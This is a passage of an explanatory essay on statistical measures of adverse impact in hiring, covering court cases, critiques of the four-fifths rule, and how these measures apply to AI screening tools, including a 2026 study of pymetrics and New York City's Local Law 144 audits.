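The difficulty is that the result depends on the prior. Suppose the employer's expert assumes that the groups are probably alike, and gives that assumption the weight of 20 earlier applicants per group, 40% of whom were selected. The probability that the ratio is below 0.80 then drops from 67% to just under half, and the employer wins on the same data. The 2025 paper reports simulations with neutral priors and with weak and strong priors favoring each side, which show how much the conclusion depends on the starting assumption. The prior can decide a case with 30 applicants but would hardly matter with thousands.

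Dunleavy could probably accept this method as a way of carrying out his own. His co-author Fred Oswald published an earlier version with Courey in *Communicating Adverse Impact Analyses Clearly* (2022). A more conventional alternative is a confidence interval around the impact ratio, which Courey and Oswald trace to a 2000 paper by Morris and Lobsenz. For the 30 applicants, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 1.70, which shows how little the data can settle. With either method, the ratio still depends on how selective the employer is, and somebody still has to decide how low a ratio is too low.

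### Selection rates are too narrow

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, largely agree with Dunleavy about lawsuits. They write that courts consider both effect size and statistical significance without a fixed rule, and that the same approach would be appropriate for an algorithm. Their main objection concerns what happens before anyone uses the tool.

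A developer can keep changing a tool until it passes, unlike an auditor, who examines past decisions and takes the procedure as given. Some researchers write the four-fifths rule into the software's objective, so that the software searches for the most accurate model with an impact ratio of at least 0.80. Commercial developers more often test a model, remove the data fields that contribute to a gap between groups, then rebuild the model and test it again. Raghavan and Kim fear that developers will learn to satisfy the test without finding out why the gap arose. A tool that scored applicants at random would be useless, but it would satisfy any comparison of selection rates.

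A developer can influence the result by choosing the test data. Adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group raises that group's measured selection rate without changing the tool. If the test includes statistical significance, the developer can also use a smaller dataset, in which a gap is less likely to be significant. This is a problem for any approach that counts a gap only if it is both significant and large, because developers who collect less data are more likely to pass. Even without manipulation, a result may not apply elsewhere, since a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta.

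Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison of selection rates but have auditors also check, before deployment, how accurately the tool predicts the outcome of interest, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and whether people with the same score have similar outcomes regardless of group. Developers can run these checks because their training data includes outcomes, such as how long past employees stayed. Nobody can run them fully after deployment, because nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed.

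Those checks are only as reliable as the outcome data. If managers underrated women in the past, a tool that reproduces their ratings will look accurate. Comparing selection rates avoids this distortion because it does not use the ratings. Error rates can also differ between two groups held to the same standard if more people in one group fall close to the cutoff, a problem Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) discuss in their study of police stops, *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*.

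Much of what Raghavan and Kim want is what Dunleavy's profession calls validation. He could fairly reply that adverse impact statistics were only meant to show when a procedure needs it. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that industrial-organizational psychologists have long used these statistics before deployment, together with evidence of validity and their own judgment. The danger they describe arises when software optimizes the statistics without that human judgment.

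In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) make the more basic objection that computer scientists turned an enforcement guideline into a definition. According to an earlier version by Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), an influential 2015 computer science paper dropped the guidelines' qualifier "generally" and defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.80 or less, for any yes-or-no decision about any two groups. It also compared each minority with the majority, whereas the guidelines use the group with the highest selection rate for comparison.

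The definition then spread through software. Watkins, McKenna and Chen surveyed seven fairness toolkits and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. One described 0.80 as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces, and another applied the threshold to false positive rates, which the guidelines never mention. They cite the toolkits' more than 600,000 downloads as a sign of the potential harm, but well over half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the only toolkit that suggested no threshold.

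This criticism hardly applies to Dunleavy. The 2017 Routledge volume he edited distinguishes adverse impact, a statistical result, from disparate impact, the legal framework for judging whether such a result is unlawful.

### Where the views part

The hardest question is whether a certain but small disparity counts. In *Disparate Statistics*, Tobia (2017) argues that courts should ask at the first step only how confident they can be that a disparity exists, however small it is, and consider its size at the second step, when the employer justifies the practice. Murphy and Jacobs would end a case over a small disparity at the first step.

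In *Apsley v. Boeing Co.* (2012), the Tenth Circuit came closer to Murphy and Jacobs's view. In June 2005 Boeing sold its Wichita division and dismissed all 10,671 employees, and the buyer, Spirit, hired 8,354 of them the next day. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that an age-neutral process would have hired 7,285 workers over 40. Spirit hired 48 fewer, or 7,237, a difference of more than four and a half standard deviations. The court said it was suspicious of a gap that persisted over thousands of decisions, but it ruled for the companies because the gap was very small in absolute numbers.

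Older workers received 99% of their expected number of jobs, but this is weak evidence of fair treatment. About 87% of the workforce was over 40, so they were bound to get most of the jobs. If Spirit had hired every younger worker and filled the remaining places with older ones, the older workers would still have received about 96% of their expected number. Garman and Sady of DCI Consulting suggested that courts might make wider use of the shortfall as a proportion of selections, but that would be a mistake where the disadvantaged group is a large majority.

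The table compares the two cases. The Boeing selection rates are estimates based on percentages in the ruling, and a favorable outcome means passing the drug test or being rehired.

| | Boston police | Boeing and Spirit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of favorable outcomes | 98.7% black, 99.7% white | 78% older, 83% younger |
| Standard deviations | 7.14 | over 4.5 |
| Impact ratio | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Share of expected favorable outcomes | 99% | 99% |
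| Variance explained | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Odds ratio | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Winner on disparate impact at the first step | Plaintiffs | Employers |

The impact ratio would predict the opposite results, since the plaintiffs whose ratio was closer to 1 won. The odds ratio fits the results best, though neither court used it. The law also differed, because the main claim in *Apsley* concerned age and required proof that discrimination was the companies' standard practice. But the Tenth Circuit also rejected the separate disparate impact claim because it found the gap too small.

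Maatman and Riley (2014) read *Jones* as setting the First Circuit apart from other courts, notably the Tenth. Tobia reports a count in which three circuits oppose a practical significance test, six endorse one and three have no clear precedent. That count places the Tenth Circuit among the opponents, although Maatman and Riley contrast it with the First. Tobia warns that the split may be narrower than it looks, because some courts use "practical significance" to mean the strength of the evidence. Still, the Fifth Circuit has dismissed a difference of 4.5 percentage points as trivial, while the First allowed a claim over a difference of one percentage point. Now that the EEOC no longer brings these cases, a private plaintiff's chances may depend partly on where the employer is.

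The views also differ on who should bear the risk of error. A significance test puts much of that risk on applicants to small employers, and a minimum effect size would also put some on applicants to large ones. The First Circuit makes the employer justify even a small gap, but then requires the plaintiffs to show with equal statistical confidence that an alternative would reduce it. A more-likely-than-not standard divides the risk more evenly, provided both sides accept the prior. Dunleavy's approach leaves the balance to whoever weighs the evidence, which is a concern when that person is paid by one of the parties.

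The First Circuit contrasted the vagueness of practical significance with the accepted 5% cutoff for statistical significance. But it adopted that cutoff because the department had not challenged it, and noted that researchers sometimes require a stricter one. The 5% cutoff is a convention, and courts could adopt a similar one for the size of a disparity. They would first have to choose a measure, though, and the Boston officers' claim would have failed under most of those in the table.

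## Applying the measures to AI screening and ranking tools

Dunleavy has said little in public about AI hiring tools. His fullest statement is from October 2016, when he spoke at an EEOC meeting on behalf of the Society for Human Resource Management. The usual term then was "big data". In *Written Testimony of Eric M. Dunleavy*, Dunleavy (2016) said that tools used for high-stakes decisions "would seem to be no different than traditional selection procedures". He thought they suited a "Uniform Guidelines style" inquiry, which would cover substantial adverse impact first, then job relatedness, then alternatives with less impact.

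Dunleavy did not explain how to decide whether an impact is substantial, and he did not mention the four-fifths rule or significance tests. The discussion below of how his approach applies to AI is therefore mostly inference from his general position.

Dunleavy pointed out some ways in which these tools differ from a written test. It can be hard to tell what a complex algorithm measures, and some algorithms keep changing, which makes it hard to isolate one procedure and study it over time. People still choose the data and the outcome to predict, and decide whether they care about adverse impact. He had seen little research on the validity or adverse impact of such tools.

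The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, later convened a committee of 40 experts on AI in employment, led by former acting EEOC chair Victoria Lipnic. According to DCI's account on JD Supra, the committee's 2022 report covers statistical methods for evaluating adverse impact and how the Uniform Guidelines apply to AI tools. SHRM reports that the committee advised employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess them.

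The evidence for Dunleavy's involvement is a conference program, Jackson Lewis' *NILG 2023 National Conference* (2023), which lists him on a panel of committee members but doesn't show which parts of the report he wrote or agreed with. He does not seem to have published his own assessment of New York City's bias-audit law, Local Law 144, though his colleagues at DCI have written about it and conducted audits under it.

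### Large applicant pools

Dunleavy observed in 2016 that automated screening may be especially useful because online applicant pools are so large. In such pools even small gaps are statistically significant, as the earlier example of 20% and 19% showed, so the analyst has to rely on measures of the gap's size. The pool doesn't have to be enormous. If 2,400 people apply for a job, half from each of two groups, and a tool passes 58% of one group and 54% of the other, the gap is just statistically significant, but the impact ratio is 0.93.

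But a large pool can contain a small group, especially when many applicants do not state their race. Suppose the same 2,400 applicants include only 90 known to be Black and 350 known to be white, and the tool passes 58% of the white applicants. The gap becomes statistically significant only if the tool passes about 46% or fewer of the Black applicants, which is an impact ratio of about 0.80. Chance remains a plausible explanation for smaller gaps even though the pool is large, so an analyst needs the count for each group.

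### Rankings and cutoffs

Many AI tools give each applicant a score or a rank. A score has no selection rate until someone sets a cutoff, and the impact ratio depends heavily on where that cutoff is. The table shows a hypothetical case in which scores follow a bell curve in both groups and the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The last row is for 200 applicants in each group.

| | Lenient cutoff | Middle cutoff | Strict cutoff |
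|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring group passing | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Lower-scoring group passing | 84% | 38% | 5.7% |
| Impact ratio | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| z | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The scores are the same in every column. An employer that passes more than about 59% of the higher-scoring group satisfies the four-fifths rule, while a more selective employer using the same tool violates it. The strict cutoff has the lowest ratio, but it leaves too few selections for its z value to reach statistical significance. An analyst who required both a ratio below 0.80 and statistical significance would therefore flag only the middle cutoff.

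A vendor therefore cannot give one impact ratio for a scoring tool without assuming how employers will use it. One solution is to report the ratio at each cutoff employers use. DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024) does this for an assessment that sorts applicants into three tiers. It compares the top tier with the other two, and the top two tiers with the bottom one. This is harder when recruiters read down a ranked list until they have enough candidates, because the cutoff then depends on how far they get, and the employer would have to record which candidates they considered.

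### Pooled results

A vendor's tool may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs, and combining the results can hide a disparity. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B for one job, and does the reverse for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.60 and a z of about 2.9, so the disparity is large and statistically significant. Across both jobs, the employer has selected 80 of 200 applicants from each group, and the ratio is 1.00.

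Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from each group, and 100 people from group A and 20 from group B apply. Another accepts 20% from each group, and 20 people from A and 100 from B apply. Each job's ratio is 1.00, but the combined selection rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a ratio of 0.43, only because more people from group B applied for the job that was harder to get. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing the groups within each job before combining the differences, but gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out.

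The changing algorithms that Dunleavy mentioned can cause the same problem over time. If one version of a tool disadvantages women and the next disadvantages men, a year of combined results may look equal. The usual remedy for a small sample is to collect data over a longer period, but that works only if the procedure stays the same. For an AI tool, the employer would need to know which version scored each applicant.

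### The 2026 study of 3.4 million applicants

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that pooling hid disparities in the results of pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. Their data cover 3,372,132 applicants, who submitted about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

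To build a model, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role with those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected because, with an average of 2,404 applications per position, an employer was unlikely to look further at them.

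The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact against a racial group if the impact ratio was below 0.80 and z was at least 1.96. They tested each position separately and left out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

With 772 positions to test for Black applicants, a 5% error rate would produce about 39 statistically significant gaps, in one direction or the other, even if no real disparity existed. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values and sets a stricter cutoff when few of them are small, so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged results should be false alarms.

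| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share recommended | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact after correction | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The overall ratios are all well above 0.80, which agrees with earlier research by pymetrics that looked only at combined results. By position, about one in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants even after the correction. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and the positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 15% of theirs. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the research, gives these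 as percentages of applicants. The paper's figures for applicants are higher, 31% and 19%.)

The disparities in these positions were large. If pymetrics had recommended every group at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. That is 29 more for every 100 applications Black applicants submitted to the affected positions, and 25 more for every 100 from Asian applicants.

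The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received an average of about 490 applications from them, while the other tested positions averaged no more than about 170. This difference may partly reflect the test itself, because a gap of a given size is easier to detect when more people apply.

Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But about half of the Black women in the data applied to at least one position that had adverse impact against Black women in particular.

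Bommasani and colleagues used a stricter test for adverse impact than section 4(D). They describe the federal standard as requiring both a ratio below 0.80 and statistical significance, but under section 4(D) a smaller gap can also be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. If a tool recommended 580 of 1,000 white applicants and 480 of 1,000 Black applicants for a position, the ratio would be 0.83 and z would be about 4.5. The researchers would not count that position as showing adverse impact, although 100 more Black applicants would have advanced at the white rate.

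Their test also drops positions where the ratio is low but the numbers are too small for statistical significance. In those cases, section 4(D) lets agencies look for more evidence. Dunleavy's looser approach, in which an analyst weighs both kinds of measure, would allow the analyst to examine both types of case (this is an inference). The correction excludes even more positions. The researchers acknowledge that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because an agency could investigate only the positions that look worst.

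The study does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how well the models predicted job performance, so they could not judge whether the models were job related. They also applied a US standard to worldwide data in which London was the most common city. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the researchers probably missed some disparities. The results come from one vendor's games and may not apply to tools that read résumés.

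Some employers also divided the recommended applicants into finer tiers, but the study does not measure disparities at those stricter cutoffs. Pymetrics had tried to remove adverse impact from its models before employers used them, so the disparities the study did find support Raghavan and Kim's concern that a tool can pass its developer's test and then fail with real applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. Comparing selection rates between groups cannot detect this problem. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found that repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. The difference suggests that relying on one vendor can cause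 the same people to be rejected repeatedly, whatever their race.

### The EEOC's 2023 guidance

The EEOC's *Select Issues*, issued on May 18, 2023, explains how to assess hiring software for adverse impact under Title VII. According to Littler, the agency called the four-fifths rule a useful "rule of thumb" and warned that smaller differences may indicate adverse impact, for example when an employer uses a tool to make many selections. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that the EEOC advised employers to ask whether a vendor had relied on the four-fifths rule or on a standard such as statistical significance. An employer following Dunleavy's approach would presumably ask for both measures and the number of applicants in each group.

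It is unclear whether the EEOC formally withdrew this guidance, but the guidance no longer reflects the agency's policy. The EEOC has stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion against the EEOC's reading of the law covers the agency's guidance documents as well as its rules. Epstein Becker Green reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected to the new enforcement plan partly because AI tools can contain "inherent biases". The guidance still explains the arithmetic, but an employer that ignores it faces little risk of EEOC enforcement.

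### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has made information about the audit public. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by race, ethnicity and sex.

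The city described these calculations as consistent with section 1607.4 of the federal regulations, which contains the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no significance test, so someone who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.70 must work out separately whether chance could explain it. The audit also does not assess whether the tool is job related. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, prefer to call it a "disparate impact audit", because it measures only that kind of bias and only by race and gender.

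For tools that produce a score, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate". As the audit vendor Holistic AI explains, this is the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The median gives every auditor the same cutoff, but employers may use a different one. If two equally large groups differ by 0.25 standard deviations, the ratio of their scoring rates is 0.82. If an employer instead sets a cutoff that only the top 10% of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio of the two groups' pass rates is about 0.63.

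Holistic AI also notes that the law gives no guidance on small samples. The rules do let auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but a group's share of the data is a poor guide to whether its sample is too small. In a pool of 50,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 900. If the tool selected 16% of that group and 20% of a comparison group of 25,000, the ratio would be 0.80 and z would be almost 3. In a pool of 100, the auditor could not use this exemption for a group of three, although a ratio based on three people is almost meaningless.

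The rules also let a vendor give an auditor pooled data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues write that the city's sample calculation appears to merge everything into one ratio. DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2023) used data from multiple employers and from applicants nationwide, as the rules permit. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. Doing so would have exposed the disparities at pymetrics. But positions with few applicants would produce unreliable ratios, and auditors would need both a significance test and a correction for multiple tests.

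### The audit of the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller's Office examined how well New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found little noncompliance. The comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

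The comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 line posing as people with complaints. Most calls never reached the department responsible for the law, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. It is therefore hard to conclude much from the small number of complaints the city receives.

Employers also have considerable discretion over whether to comply. The law covers tools that "substantially assist" an employment decision, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Wright and colleagues as evidence that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. If an employer has published no audit, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

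The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review bias audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers conduct them every year. It would not commit to looking for violations that no one had reported. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement if the city follows through, although their employer, DCI, sells the audits that stricter enforcement would encourage.
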